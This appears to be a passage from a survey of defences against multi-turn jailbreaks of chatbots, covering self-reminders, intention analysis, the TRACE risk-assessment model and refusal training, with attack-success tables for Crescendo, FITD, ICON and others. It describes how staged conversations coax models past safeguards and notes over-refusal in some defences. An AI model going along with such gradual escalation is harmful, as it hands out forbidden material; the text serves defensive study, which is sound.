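One possible explanation is *instruction drift*, in which instructions lose influence as a conversation grows. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* by letting two copies of a chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds. Each copy had its own system prompt, such as one telling it to always reply in French. At every round, they replaced the latest message with a test question and used a short program to score how well the reply followed the system prompt.

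Over 200 conversations, Llama 2 70B gradually stopped following its own system prompt. It also began to follow the other copy's instructions, which it could only pick up from that copy's messages.

Li and colleagues suspected that the cause lay in *attention*, the mechanism by which a language model weights all earlier tokens when it generates the next one. The weights add up to 1. If the system prompt consists of the first *s* tokens, its share of the attention at position *t* is

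π(*t*) = α₁ + α₂ + … + αₛ

where each α is the weight of one token. If all tokens had equal weight, the share would be *s*/*t* and would shrink steadily as the text grew. In the measurements, which they illustrate with one part of a smaller Llama 2 model, it stayed almost constant during each reply and dropped sharply from one turn to the next. They acknowledge that this only shows fading attention and drift occurring together.

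They then tried to raise the share directly by replacing π with πᵏ, where *k* is between 0 and 1. With *k* = 0.5, a share of 9% becomes 30%. The change made the model follow its system prompt more consistently. Repeating the system prompt before the user's messages also helped, most of all in the later turns, but it took up a substantial part of the context window.

Newer experiments mostly find drift, though it is not always large. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites Robinette and colleagues, who found that compliance with instructions fell in several model architectures as conversations grew longer. In a small test in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026), a model told to answer in French did so throughout 78% of eight-turn conversations. Extra attention to the system prompt raised this to 84–91%, but with only 32 conversations per condition, the differences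 were not statistically significant.

If fading were the main problem in staged conversations, repeating the reminder should largely solve it. Suppose the system prompt consists of 300 tokens of safety text, each question has 50 tokens and each answer has 300. When the model starts its tenth reply, the system prompt makes up 300 of 3,500 tokens, or about 9%. If the operator also puts 50 tokens of safety text around each question, safety text makes up 800 of 4,000 tokens, or 20%. By the hundredth reply, the shares are about 1% without the repeated text and 13% with it. Models don't attend to all tokens equally, but repetition keeps the safety text's share of the conversation from falling close to zero. It also puts a reminder directly before every reply.

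In ordinary tasks, repeating an instruction can be enough. *Drift No More?* (2025) gives an example in which Llama-3.1-8B exceeded a word limit on the second and third turns, then kept to it again when a reminder restated it on the fourth. Miah and colleagues added a reminder at every turn for a version of the same model, but attacks still succeeded on 44.0% of goals.

The length of the conversations also suggests that distance from the instruction is not the only reason the reminder fails to stop some attacks. If it were, the reminder should have worked best against short attacks. However, it reduced ICON's success rate by only 29% in three-turn conversations, and Crescendo's by 65% in conversations of up to ten turns. This is not a clean comparison, because the attacks differ in other ways and their results come from different judges.

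However, drift can't be ruled out as a partial cause, because Miah and colleagues repeated only the general request to be responsible. They gave the instructions to judge the whole conversation, which matter most against staging, only once, at the start. A fair test would compare repeating those instructions at every turn with giving them only once.

Repeating the policy also leaves the rest of the conversation in place. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, the model was drawn towards the other copy's instructions, and a reminder doesn't remove that kind of influence. *DIAL* (2026) provides further evidence that keeping an instruction recent isn't enough. Its method steers a model towards a chosen concept at every token, so the steering is always recent, but the effect still weakened over ten turns. A variant whose training included earlier conversation turns held up much better, scoring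 between 1.33 and 1.49 throughout, compared with 0.75 at the tenth turn for the standard version. The problem may therefore be partly that models learn to follow instructions mostly in single exchanges.

### Does the model misapply the rule?

The other explanation is that the model still has access to the rule but treats the latest request as acceptable under it. Suppose the quiz programme's operator adds "Never reveal tomorrow's answer" to every message. The contestant asks which century the quiz will cover, and the chatbot tells them. The reply doesn't obviously break the rule, even though the rule was right next to the question. Repeating it more often would not help, because it doesn't specify how many hints amount to revealing the answer.

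The original Self-Reminder has the same gap. It forbids harmful content but doesn't explain what counts as harmful when a user collects it in pieces. The system prompt that Miah and colleagues added addresses this, but the model still has to work out where a conversation is heading, which is difficult for a model with 8 billion parameters.

Tests by Zhang and colleagues give some support to this explanation. Removing the written analysis nearly tripled the attack success rate against ChatGPT, from 3.6% to 10.5%. Both prompts contained the priority rule, so the difference came from how the model applied it. The tests used single messages, but weighing up a request should matter at least as much when the relevant facts are spread over several turns.

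*Dead text or binding clause?* (2026) describes DriftBench, a benchmark that measures how often models accurately restate a constraint while violating it. Forgetting doesn't easily explain these cases. They don't prove that the model misjudged whether its reply broke the rule either, since it might recognise the reply as a violation and produce it anyway because the conversation makes that reply more likely.

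*SafeDialBench* (2025) reports that safety scores in staged conversations stay stable for three or four turns and then fall sharply. If the instructions lost influence gradually, the scores would more likely decline gradually too. But the sharp fall may occur because that is when most of the test conversations ask for something harmful, so the result doesn't distinguish between the explanations.

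A more direct experiment would ask the model, after each reply in a staged conversation, to state the rule and then to judge whether that reply complied. A model that has lost the instruction should fail the first question. A model that misapplies the rule should state it correctly but wrongly claim that its reply complied. If a model answers both questions correctly but still kept helping, a clearer reminder or better analysis will probably not be enough. The questions would have to be asked in a copy of the conversation, since asking them in the original would itself remind the model of the rule.

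### When a reminder is worth its cost

The case for reminders is mainly practical. An operator without access to a model's weights can still add one, and can change the wording within minutes if a new attack appears. The original reminder adds about 50 tokens to each message and needs no separate guard model, which took about 0.7 seconds per check in the previous section's speed test. For so little overhead, a reduction from 74.9% to 44.0% is considerable, especially if other layers catch some of the remaining attacks.

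The larger drawback is that the chatbot fully answers fewer harmless prompts. An operator could limit this by adding the reminder only when a conversation looks suspicious, much as Anthropic adds instructions to Claude's system prompt when a classifier detects likely misuse. Suppose a classifier flags 60% of staged attacks early enough, along with 5% of harmless conversations, and the reminder works equally well on flagged and unflagged ones. With the averages from the comparison, the attack success rate would be about 56%, and the chatbot would fully answer about 91% of harmless prompts. The operator would recover nearly all of the lost answers but give up 40% of the protection, because the reminder would be missing from attacks that the classifier didn't flag in time.

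In *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, Hu and Hooi (2026) extend selective reminders. They criticise fixed safety prompts because they do not improve after failures. In their system, a language model labels each input by the type of attack it resembles. The system then retrieves up to two matching rules from a memory of earlier failures and adds instructions based on them. When an attack succeeds, the system writes a new rule about the attack method, so the rule can also apply to other harmful topics.

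They tested this on four families of jailbreaks but not specifically on staged conversations. If the system labels an input as benign, it retrieves no rules for it and learns nothing if the answer turns out to be harmful. Most messages in a staged conversation look benign, so the labelling step would need to take the earlier turns into account.

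## Intention Analysis and TRACE: working out what the user is after

A self-reminder tells the model to behave responsibly but leaves it to work out what the user wants. Intent detection makes this a separate step. The model first states what the user seems to be after, then uses that statement when it answers. Researchers first tried this on single messages. TRACE, the defence that Miah and colleagues built and tested in the comparison from the first section, applies it to the whole conversation history.

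### Intention Analysis: first the aim, then the answer

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Intention Analysis Makes LLMs A Good Jailbreak Defender*, divided each reply into two stages. (They are not the team behind goal prioritization, whose first author is also named Zhang.) In the first stage, the model gets the user's message with an instruction to identify its essential intention, paying particular attention to safety, ethics and legality. In the second, it gets that exchange back with an instruction to answer the original message, keep the intention in mind and follow its safety policy:

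*intention* = model(first instruction, message)

*answer* = model(first instruction, message, *intention*, second instruction)

The method needs no training. Across eight models and up to five types of single-message jailbreak, it cut the average attack success rate by 48.2 percentage points, from about 51% to 2%. On Vicuna-7B, it lowered the rate from 79.0% to 2.9%, while Self-Reminder lowered it to 48.0%.

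These figures are now mostly of historical interest, since the models date from 2023 and 2024. The scoring was also crude. For most of the attacks, Zhang and colleagues counted a reply as harmful unless it contained a typical refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry". This method counted harmless replies without such a phrase as successful attacks and missed replies that apologised and then helped.

The extra stage raised the average time per reply on Vicuna-7B from 10.2 to 17.3 seconds. A version that saves compute by running both stages in one pass did about as well on Vicuna-13B, but on the weaker ChatGLM-6B it let through 39.0% of one set of attacks, compared with 6.1% for the two-stage version. Most models answered everyday questions about as well with the defence as without it. Two of the stronger models declined more, with Llama-3-8B's win rate against a reference model falling from 78.8%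 to 69.6% and DeepSeek-67B's from 86.4% to 78.6%.

Zhang and colleagues replaced the intentions that the model had written with a meaningless placeholder or random tokens. Attacks succeeded more often, but the success rate on this test set stayed below 10% even when none of the intentions were correct, so a good part of the protection did not depend on knowing what the user wanted. The researchers attribute this to the format of the exchange. The second instruction probably also contributed, since it tells the model to follow its safety policy and so works much like a self-reminder.

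Even models that identified the user's intention almost every time sometimes gave harmful final replies, at rates ranging from 0.3% for Vicuna-7B to 19.3% for MPT-30B.

### The aim of a message and the aim of a conversation

The jailbreaks in these tests hid a harmful question inside a long or distracting message, so the first stage had something to find. The early messages of a staged conversation may contain no harmful question. When the quiz contestant asks which century tomorrow's quiz will cover, it is accurate to say that the user wants to know the century. The aim of finding out the quiz answer shows only in the order of the questions and how they narrow.

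An operator could give Intention Analysis the whole history, but two difficulties would remain. The instruction directs the model to the latest query, which may have an innocent purpose of its own. A sequence of questions also usually fits more than one purpose, but the method produces a single statement of intent. If the model writes "the user is curious about the programme", the second stage builds on that statement, and the model never considers the less charitable explanation.

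### From cues to an action

TRACE is a version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that writes a structured assessment before every reply. The user sees only the reply. The assessment covers the conversation up to and including the new message, and the model completes it in a fixed order:

1. **Cues.** The model looks for signs of manipulation from a list of eleven, and for each one it cites the turn and gives a reason. The list has four groups: social pressure on the chatbot, patterns that develop across turns, reframing of the request, and persistence or concealment after a refusal. A sensitive topic is not a cue.
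2. **Two readings.** The model makes the best case that the user's purpose is benign and the best case that it is adversarial. It then rates the plausibility of each from 1 to 10.
3. **Risk score.** The model rates the conversation from 1 to 5.
4. **Action.** The risk score determines whether the model allows the request, answers with caution or declines.

| Risk score | Meaning | Action |
|---|---|---|
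| 1 | Benign | Allow |
| 2 | Sensitive topic, but credibly benign | Allow |
| 3 | The conversation is heading towards harm, but a helpful answer to this message would not be harmful | Caution |
| 4 | A helpful answer to this message would be harmful, though the wording disguises it | Decline |
| 5 | The harmful purpose is plain | Decline |

The model judges the risk score from the cues and readings using written definitions rather than a formula, and it is instructed not to go by the number of cues. Two boundaries are important. The score rises from 2 to 3 when the turns together show a harmful direction that no single turn would show. It rises from 3 to 4 when a natural, helpful answer to the current message would have to contain harmful material.

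Under "caution", the model stays on the topic and gives general background, but leaves out specifics that would bring a malicious user closer to their goal. A guard model that labels text as safe or unsafe has no equivalent. This option matters in staged conversations because many turns fall between a harmless question and a forbidden one.

### The quiz conversation, scored

The table below applies the scheme to the quiz contestant. The scores are invented, but Miah and colleagues give examples with similar combinations of readings, risk score and action.

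| Turn | The contestant asks for | Cues | Benign | Adversarial | Risk | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the century | none | 9 | 2 | 1 | Allow |
| 2 | the country | none | 8 | 3 | 2 | Allow |
| 3 | a hint | gradual escalation | 6 | 5 | 3 | Caution |
| 4 | a second hint that leaves one possible answer | gradual escalation | 4 | 7 | 4 | Decline |
| 5 | confirmation of the name | gradual escalation, persistence after a refusal | 1 | 9 | 5 | Decline |

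At turn 3, the pattern suggests what the contestant is trying to find out, but the chatbot can still give a hint without narrowing down the possible answers. At turn 4, any useful hint would give the answer away.

Another contestant might ask about the century and the country and then about the prize money. That conversation's score never exceeds 2, and the chatbot answers every question. But the first contestant also learns the century and the country before the chatbot becomes careful, and the chatbot can't take those answers back.

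### Why score two readings?

Miah and colleagues want to prevent the model from reaching a verdict too early. They cite research showing that a model's step-by-step reasoning can become a justification for an answer it has already chosen. A safety model might classify a topic as sensitive and then generate reasons to refuse, or classify a request as fictional and then generate reasons to help. To try to prevent this, they have the model make the best case for both readings. The idea comes from the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, a procedure developed for intelligence analysts, which Richards Heuer described in a 1999 book from the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence. Analysts list every plausible explanation and check the evidence against each, so that they don't stop at the first one that seems good enough.

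The two ratings are independent, so they need not add up to 10. Both readings could score 6 if the conversation contains real evidence for each, or 2 if it contains little evidence for either. A single ratio would be 1 in both cases and hide the difference.

In the tests, TRACE's action varied with both readings. Among turns with an adversarial score of 5 or 6, it went from mostly declining to mostly allowing as the benign score rose from 2 to 8. One would expect this correlation in a model trained on such assessments, and it does not show that the benign reading improves the defence. Testing that would require training a version with only the adversarial reading, but the paper's ablation (a test of what happens without certain components) changed the reward and the training data instead.

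### How the model learned to assess

The training conversations came from three sources: 4,000 attacks generated by five automated frameworks, 2,400 ordinary dialogues, and 600 harmless dialogues about sensitive subjects. Miah and colleagues split each conversation into one example per turn, each ending with a user message. The correct label for an attack's early examples is often "allow", so the model does not learn that everything in an attack is dangerous.

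Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the model assessments, and two graduate students independently labelled 200 examples to check them. On the choice of action, the students' agreement with each other was 0.92, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their agreement with Claude was 0.82 and 0.81, which is good, but the gap is larger than for the other scores because a one-point difference in risk can turn a caution into a refusal.

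In the first stage of training, the model learned to imitate these assessments and the replies that went with them. In the second, it learned by reinforcement. For each example it wrote eight outputs, and training made the better-rewarded ones more likely. Half the reward depended on the model's behaviour, 30% on the risk score and 20% on the cues. The reward for the risk score was lopsided:

- 1 for the correct score;
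- −0.2 for a score one point too high;
- −0.4 for a score one point too low;
- −1 for an error of two points or more.

Underestimating the risk by one point is therefore penalised twice as heavily as overestimating it. Suppose the correct score is either 3 or 4, and *p* is the probability that it is 4. The expected reward is *p* − 0.2(1 − *p*) for answering 4 and (1 − *p*) − 0.4*p* for answering 3, so 4 becomes the better answer once *p* exceeds 0.46. With a symmetrical penalty the threshold would be 0.50, so the asymmetry favours the higher score only when the two are almost equally likely.

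The behavioural part of the reward discourages excessive caution. A separate model judged whether each reply refused, whether it was informative and whether it was harmful. The reward penalised refusing a request that should have been allowed as heavily as giving a harmful answer. The simpler reward described in the first section lacked this balance and made the model refuse over a third of one set of harmless prompts.

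Imitation training alone lowered the average attack success rate to 29.0%, and the model fully answered 90.1% of harmless prompts. Adding reinforcement learning halved the attack success rate to 14.5% and raised the share of harmless prompts answered in full to 93.3%.

### Results, and how far they carry over

Compared with the undefended model (74.9% and 93.0%), TRACE prevented most of the successful attacks without measurably increasing over-refusal. None of the six other methods came close to matching it on both. Miah and colleagues then repeated the training on Qwen3-8B, a model from a different family.

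| Attack | Llama-3.1-8B, no defence | Llama-3.1-8B, TRACE | Qwen3-8B, no defence | Qwen3-8B, TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-Teaming | 90.8% | 20.8% | 97.5% | 19.2% |
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 14.2% | 89.2% | 14.2% |
| ActorAttack | 45.0% | 4.2% | 37.5% | 2.5% |
| Chain-of-Attacks | 98.3% | 21.7% | 93.3% | 25.0% |
| ICON | 86.7% | 1.7% | 100.0% | 1.7% |
| FITD (not in training) | 80.8% | 20.0% | 89.9% | 15.0% |
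| AMA (not in training) | 48.3% | 19.2% | 31.7% | 19.2% |
| Average | 74.9% | 14.5% | 77.0% | 13.8% |

The averages for the two models are almost the same, which suggests the method doesn't depend on a peculiarity of Llama. But the Qwen3-8B test measured only attack success, and a compliance rate would have made the result more convincing.

On Llama, TRACE reduced ASR by an average of 84% for the five attacks used in its training, but by 70% for the two that were not. Its lead over the strongest rival, STAIR (covered in the next section), was also much narrower on those two attacks, at five of the 120 goals on FITD and one on AMA. STAIR fully answered only 53.1% of harmless prompts, so TRACE is still far more usable, but it is not clearly better at stopping an unfamiliar attack.

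FITD was not completely new to the designers either. No FITD conversations were in the training data, but they knew about the attack when they wrote the list of cues. Miah and colleagues cite both the FITD paper and the "foot in the door" effect in psychology, which gives the attack its name, as models for their cue of gradual escalation. AMA is therefore the cleaner test, and it showed the smallest relative improvement on both models.

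Repeated single-message attacks also worked fairly well against TRACE. AutoDAN-Turbo, an automated system for such attacks, beat the Llama version of TRACE on 11.7% of goals within three attempts and 38.3% within ten, compared with 67.5% and 90.8% without TRACE. The 38.3% is higher than any of TRACE's rates in the table above, but the numbers of attempts differ too much for a direct comparison.

In the assessments, TRACE flagged at least one cue on 4% of first turns and 85% of seventh turns. It allowed 97% of messages on the first turn and declined 76% on the seventh. Some of the increase is because the harmful request usually comes at the end of an attack.

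Miah and colleagues conclude that the cues respond to manipulation and not to sensitive topics, because the cue rate was near zero in harmless conversations. That would follow if the harmless conversations were about sensitive topics, but the paper describes them only as benign. A long, innocent conversation about poisons or explosives would be a harder test.

TRACE needs no second model, but it has to write its assessment before the user gets an answer. The assessment averaged 251 tokens per turn in harmless conversations, 348 for harmless prompts on sensitive subjects and 521 in attacks. At 100 tokens a second, it would delay each reply in an ordinary conversation by about 2.5 seconds, over three times the delay from a Llama Guard 4 check in the speed test described earlier. STAIR's reasoning was longer in all three settings, at 594, 499 and 660 tokens.

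### Does a list of tactics help a model without special training?

TRACE learned to use its list of cues from thousands of examples. A simpler option is to put such a list into the prompt of a strong general model. Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) tried this with GPT-5 in *Guarding the Guardrails*. The study appeared in July 2026 in the proceedings of IASEAI, a conference on safe and ethical AI.

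The researchers first collected attacks by having 48 master's students at Sapienza University of Rome try to get forbidden output from Minerva-7B, a small model for Italian and English. The two-hour sessions produced 1,364 conversations, most of them in Italian. The researchers labelled each one with a taxonomy that sorts jailbreak tactics into seven families by how they work rather than by the kind of harm they aim at. Sorting by method is sensible for staged conversations because their middle turns may contain no harm to classify.

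GPT-5 then read the user's side of 91 successful attacks and judged whether the user was attempting a jailbreak. It detected 65.9% of the attacks without the taxonomy and 78.0% with it. Adding the taxonomy turned 13 misses into detections and two detections into misses. If the taxonomy made no real difference, a split that uneven would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. GPT-5 missed 18 attacks (19.8%) both with and without it.

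The improvement is therefore probably real, but the prompt, which is full of jailbreak tactics, may have made GPT-5 more suspicious rather than better at judging intent. All 91 conversations were attacks, so a detector that called every user an attacker would have scored 100%. Giarrusso and colleagues consider false alarms the less serious error because they only block harmless prompts. That is hard to accept for a chatbot with mostly harmless users, and the study can't show how many harmless prompts a more suspicious GPT-5 would have blocked.

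A second test casts more doubt on whether GPT-5 understood the tactics. This time it read both sides of the conversation, except the chatbot's last reply, and had to name the tactics in use. Although it could often tell that something was wrong, on average it identified 22% of the correct tactic families without the taxonomy and 26% with it.

People find this difficult too. When the two students who checked TRACE's training data listed the cues in a conversation, on average 71% of the cues that either of them named were named by both. They agreed much more closely on the risk score. This is a good reason for TRACE not to calculate its risk score from the cues, and for operators not to treat the named cue as a reliable explanation of why the model refused.

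### What the user leaves out

All these methods infer intent from what the user writes. If a nurse and a poisoner send the same messages in the same order, the system cannot tell them apart. It can only estimate how common such a sequence is among people with good purposes and people with bad ones, and there are far more people with good purposes.

Suppose 100 in 100,000 conversations are attacks, and a detector flags 85% of the attacks and 1% of the harmless conversations. It will flag 85 attacks and 999 harmless conversations, so an operator who refused every flagged user would be wrong more than nine times out of ten. This high rate of false alarms is the best argument for TRACE's "caution", which gives an innocent user a less detailed answer instead of a refusal.

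Another approach is to look for the user's intent in the answer, on the reasoning that the answer has to contain what the user wanted, however they disguised the request. *Reactivating Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called SENTINEL that compares the prompt with the reply while the model is writing it. SENTINEL picks out the passages that match in meaning, estimates from the model's internal activity how harmful they are, and stops the reply if the estimate is too high.

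With SENTINEL, seven types of single-prompt attack on four small models had success rates between 0% and 7.3%. But SENTINEL also raised the refusal rate on harmless questions that sound risky, for example from 7.4% to 29.7% on Llama-3-8B. Chen and colleagues did not test staged conversations, in which each answer may match a harmless-looking question.

The second limitation is timing. TRACE answers nearly all first messages in full, as it should, because there is no evidence against the user yet. A user who gets enough from the early turns can stop before a pattern appears. TRACE also observes only one conversation, so it has no record of earlier turns when a user starts a new one.

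The cue list is fixed, and Miah and colleagues expect new tactics to fall outside it, so they recommend checking it regularly against newly observed attacks. This gap is less serious because the readings and the risk score don't depend strictly on the cues, so the model can still recognise a harmful direction that the list doesn't name. Updating the list takes work, though, since a new cue probably needs newly labelled conversations and another round of training.

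An attacker may also know how the assessment works, because Miah and colleagues printed the full instructions in their paper and released the model. They acknowledge that such an attacker could try to avoid the listed cues or influence the assessment itself, and they leave hardening TRACE against this to future work. The seven attacks in their comparison adapted to TRACE's replies, but none was designed to defeat TRACE. Chen and colleagues did test SENTINEL against an attacker who targeted it and had full access to the underlying model, and the success rate on Vicuna-7B stayed between 3.0% and 6.7%.

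TRACE's refusals can also reveal to a user what gave the attempt away. The instructions warn against refusals that teach the user what to avoid next time, but in one of the paper's examples, the model refuses and explains which pattern across the four turns made it suspicious. That explanation would help both an honest user and someone planning a second attempt.

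## Red-Queen-Guard, X-Guard and STAIR: training the model itself to refuse

TRACE learned to write an assessment before deciding whether to decline. In most refusal training, developers instead give the model harmful requests paired with the replies it should produce, and the model learns to decline without a separate assessment. This adds no delay to the reply, but a model can do well on these examples just by learning what a forbidden request usually looks like, and the request in a staged conversation may never look like that.

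### What refusal training rewards

Developers mainly use two methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example replies, including refusals of harmful requests. In preference training, each request comes with a better and a worse reply, and the model learns to favour the better one. A common form, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), compares the model with a frozen copy from before the training. Its loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

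loss = −log σ(β · (log *r*₊ − log *r*₋))

Here *r*₊ is the probability of the better reply under the model being trained, divided by its probability under the frozen copy, and *r*₋ is the same ratio for the worse reply. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the loss responds to the difference. At the start, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. With β set to 1, if training makes the refusal twice as likely and the harmful reply half as likely, the loss falls to 0.22.

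Neither method specifies why the refusal is better, so the model can lower the loss by relying on any feature of a request that goes along with refusals in the training data. That feature could be the harmful purpose, an alarming word or a blunt demand for instructions.

The model can also learn a shortcut from the wording of refusals. *STAIR* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the result of direct refusal training as "shallow alignment", a term from earlier research. (This team is different from the two Zhang-led teams in earlier sections.) Refusals tend to open with the same few words, such as "I'm sorry", and much of what the model learns is when to produce them. If an attack gets the model to start its reply without them, the model will probably go on to give the harmful answer.

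STAIR's tests show that a model can refuse most openly harmful prompts and still be vulnerable to jailbreaks. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused 88% of the openly harmful prompts in XSTest, but averaged only 0.41 out of 1 for safety against two kinds of single-message jailbreak. Further preference training, in which the model rated its own replies, raised the refusal rate to 99% but the jailbreak score only to 0.46.

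### When the history already contains helpful answers

By the fourth question, the quiz contestant's conversation contains three friendly replies that each begin with an answer. A language model generates text that fits what came before, and a fourth friendly answer fits better than a refusal. The contestant's message can also be very short, because the earlier turns contain whatever it leaves out. A model that relies on the wording of the request or the usual opening of a refusal then has few cues to refuse.

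Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, looked for this effect inside two versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. One was the standard model. The other had *circuit breakers*, a form of training that works on the model's internal representations, the lists of numbers it computes for each token. If *h* is the original representation of a token in a harmful exchange and *h*′ the new one, the training reduces

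max(0, cos(*h*, *h*′))

The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Once they are at right angles, the model can no longer continue the harmful answer normally and may produce nonsense instead. A second part of the loss keeps the representations of harmless exchanges unchanged.

In tests by the developers of circuit breakers, unfamiliar single-message attacks succeeded only 3.8% of the time on average. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft tested ten harmful goals using an automated version of Crescendo, an attack that escalates gradually. It succeeded in 54.2% of attempts against the model with circuit breakers and 64.2% against the standard one. Much of this modest reduction came from one goal, where the success rate fell from 55.6% to 7.1%. On another goal, the rate rose from 52.9% to 62.5%.

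To find out why, the team trained a probe, a small classifier that takes internal representations as input, on 4,800 single exchanges, half of them harmful. It labelled more than 99% of the held-out tokens correctly. The researchers then took five successful staged attacks and varied how many of the preceding turns the model processed with the final harmful answer. As they added turns, the probe generally labelled fewer of the answer's tokens as harmful, and in most cases the sharpest drop came with the first added turn. When they replaced the whole history with a blunt request for the same material, the share labelled harmful rose in every case. The answer was identical each time, so the difference must come from the preceding text.

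Bullwinkel and colleagues also hid the model's earlier answers while it processed the final one. In some conversations, the probe then labelled more of the final answer as harmful, which suggests the earlier answers had made it look like a harmless continuation. In others, hiding them made little difference, and the researchers suspect the user's messages mattered more. Putting the whole history into one long user message gave almost the same results as the original conversation. The model therefore doesn't seem to give its own earlier answers special weight, and the effect comes from what the history contains.

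The evidence is limited to five hand-made conversations, one attack and one base model. The probe was also trained on single exchanges and, as Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge, may respond to some other difference between those and long conversations. Adding harmless turns on an unrelated subject before a harmful answer would help test this. If the probe's readings fell just as much, the length or format of the conversation would explain more of the drop than its content.

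### The model may register the harm and still comply

If the model treats the last step of an attack as harmless, training has to teach it to recognise the harm. Husieva and Alvarez (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, suggest that the problem may lie elsewhere. They studied Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B under three attacks: Crescendo, ActorAttack and X-Teaming. For each model, they calculated a "harmfulness direction":

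*d* = average representation of harmful conversations − average representation of harmless ones

They paired each harmful goal with a harmless one on the same topic, so that the direction would reflect harm rather than a topic such as chemistry. They took the representations near the end of the user's message, before the model began to answer. The further a new conversation lies along *d*, the more it resembles the harmful ones.

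Harmful and harmless conversations became easier to tell apart as the attacks progressed, and the separation was generally better when the model had the full conversation rather than only the latest message. The harmfulness direction was also only weakly aligned with a direction separating successful attacks from failed ones, which Husieva and Alvarez use as a stand-in for refusal. They conclude that staged attacks don't succeed by suppressing the model's internal representation of harm, so a model can represent a conversation as harmful and still answer.

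These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the two studies examined different parts of the exchange. Bullwinkel and colleagues examined the model's answer, using a probe trained on single exchanges, while Husieva and Alvarez examined the user's message, using directions calculated from staged conversations. Both could be right if the model detects the harm while processing the request but then generates an answer that resembles its harmless ones. Husieva and Alvarez also found that directions calculated from single requests were less reliable than those from staged conversations, which fits the poor performance of circuit breakers.

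If the information about harm is already present in the model, training mainly has to connect it to refusal. But the new study is correlational, and the paper notes that late messages in an attack may simply be more openly harmful, which would make them easier to separate even if the model did not understand where the conversation was heading. The study's stand-in for refusal could also reflect other differences between successful and failed attacks.

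### A warning sign that mostly disappears

Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, tested another internal signal. An existing detector, GradSafe, adds a compliant opening such as "Sure" to the user's message. It then computes the gradient, which describes how the model's weights would have to change to make that opening more likely. Harmful messages tend to produce gradients that point in a similar direction, so the score is

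score = cos(gradient for this message, average gradient for known harmful messages)

To apply this to conversations, Sheta and colleagues scored the user's messages one at a time, in overlapping groups of up to seven, or all joined together. When they scored groups, they used the highest group score for the whole conversation. The table gives the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless conversation. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

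| Attacks and harmless conversations | Model | One message | Three messages | All messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written attacks, synthetic conversations | Llama-3.1-8B | not reported | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Human-written attacks, real conversations | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Successful Crescendo attacks, real conversations | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Human-written attacks, real conversations | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.59 |

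The human-written attacks were 537 conversations from a public dataset. The 183 synthetic conversations were polished exchanges about subjects such as cooking and travel, and the 2,000 real ones came from logs of people using chatbots. The detector was much less accurate on the real conversations. A threshold chosen on the synthetic conversations for groups of three messages flagged 91% of the real ones as attacks. Sheta and colleagues deliberately left in some real conversations that contained jailbreak attempts, so the true error rate is probably somewhat lower.

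The detector often scored the messages in successful Crescendo attacks as less suspicious than those of ordinary users. Sheta and colleagues attribute this partly to the attack messages' neutral, formal wording. Length may also have contributed, because the successful attacks averaged about three user messages, while many of the harmless conversations were longer and so had more chances to produce one high score. But the detector did no better when all the messages were joined into a single text, which gives each conversation only one score.

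On Llama, adding more messages weakened the signal, and the researchers suggest that harmless text dilutes it. On Qwen, the detector did slightly better with the full history, so this explanation may not apply to other models. Three attempts to improve the detector failed, including one that built the reference gradient from staged attacks.

The study gives only indirect support to the suspicion that safety training is tied to local wording. GradSafe measures how a model's weights respond to a compliant opening, which is related to the decision to refuse but not the same thing. It also never processed the chatbot's answers, where the harmful material in a Crescendo attack usually appears.

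### X-Guard and Red-Queen-Guard: adding staged attacks to the training data

One remedy is to train the model on staged conversations. X-Guard and Red-Queen-Guard both do this, and their developers published them alongside the X-Teaming and Red Queen attacks, respectively. For the side-by-side comparison, Miah and colleagues used the released data to retrain Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each method.

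X-Guard uses supervised fine-tuning on 20,000 staged conversations covering 13 kinds of harm, mixed with 10,000 general instruction examples to preserve the model's other abilities. Red-Queen-Guard uses DPO on 11,200 preference pairs. Each pair contains a staged conversation with a better and a worse reply, and a much larger model, Llama-3.1-405B, wrote the better replies. Both methods train a small set of additional weights and leave the original weights unchanged, which keeps training compute fairly low. Unlike TRACE or a guard model, neither adds computation when the chatbot replies.

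Jiang, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Red Queen*, report that their defence lowered the success rate of their own attack to below 1% without hurting the model's performance on standard benchmarks. In the comparison, the same training data gave much more mixed results:

| Attack | No defence | X-Guard | Red-Queen-Guard | STAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-Teaming | 90.8% | 58.3% | 30.8% | 44.2% |
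| Crescendo | 74.2% | 28.3% | 20.8% | 10.0% |
| ActorAttack | 45.0% | 19.2% | 9.2% | 10.0% |
| Chain-of-Attacks | 98.3% | 79.2% | 45.8% | 42.5% |
| ICON | 86.7% | 65.0% | 80.0% | 69.2% |
| FITD | 80.8% | 37.5% | 47.5% | 24.2% |
| AMA | 48.3% | 23.3% | 28.3% | 20.0% |
| Average ASR | 74.9% | 44.4% | 37.5% | 31.4% |
| Harmless prompts fully answered | 93.0% | 87.5% | 78.8% | 53.1% |

Red-Queen-Guard cut ActorAttack's success rate by 80% and Crescendo's by 72%. Against ICON, it blocked only eight of the 120 goals, and each successful attack took only 1.1 times as much effort as before.

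### STAIR: reasoning about safety before answering

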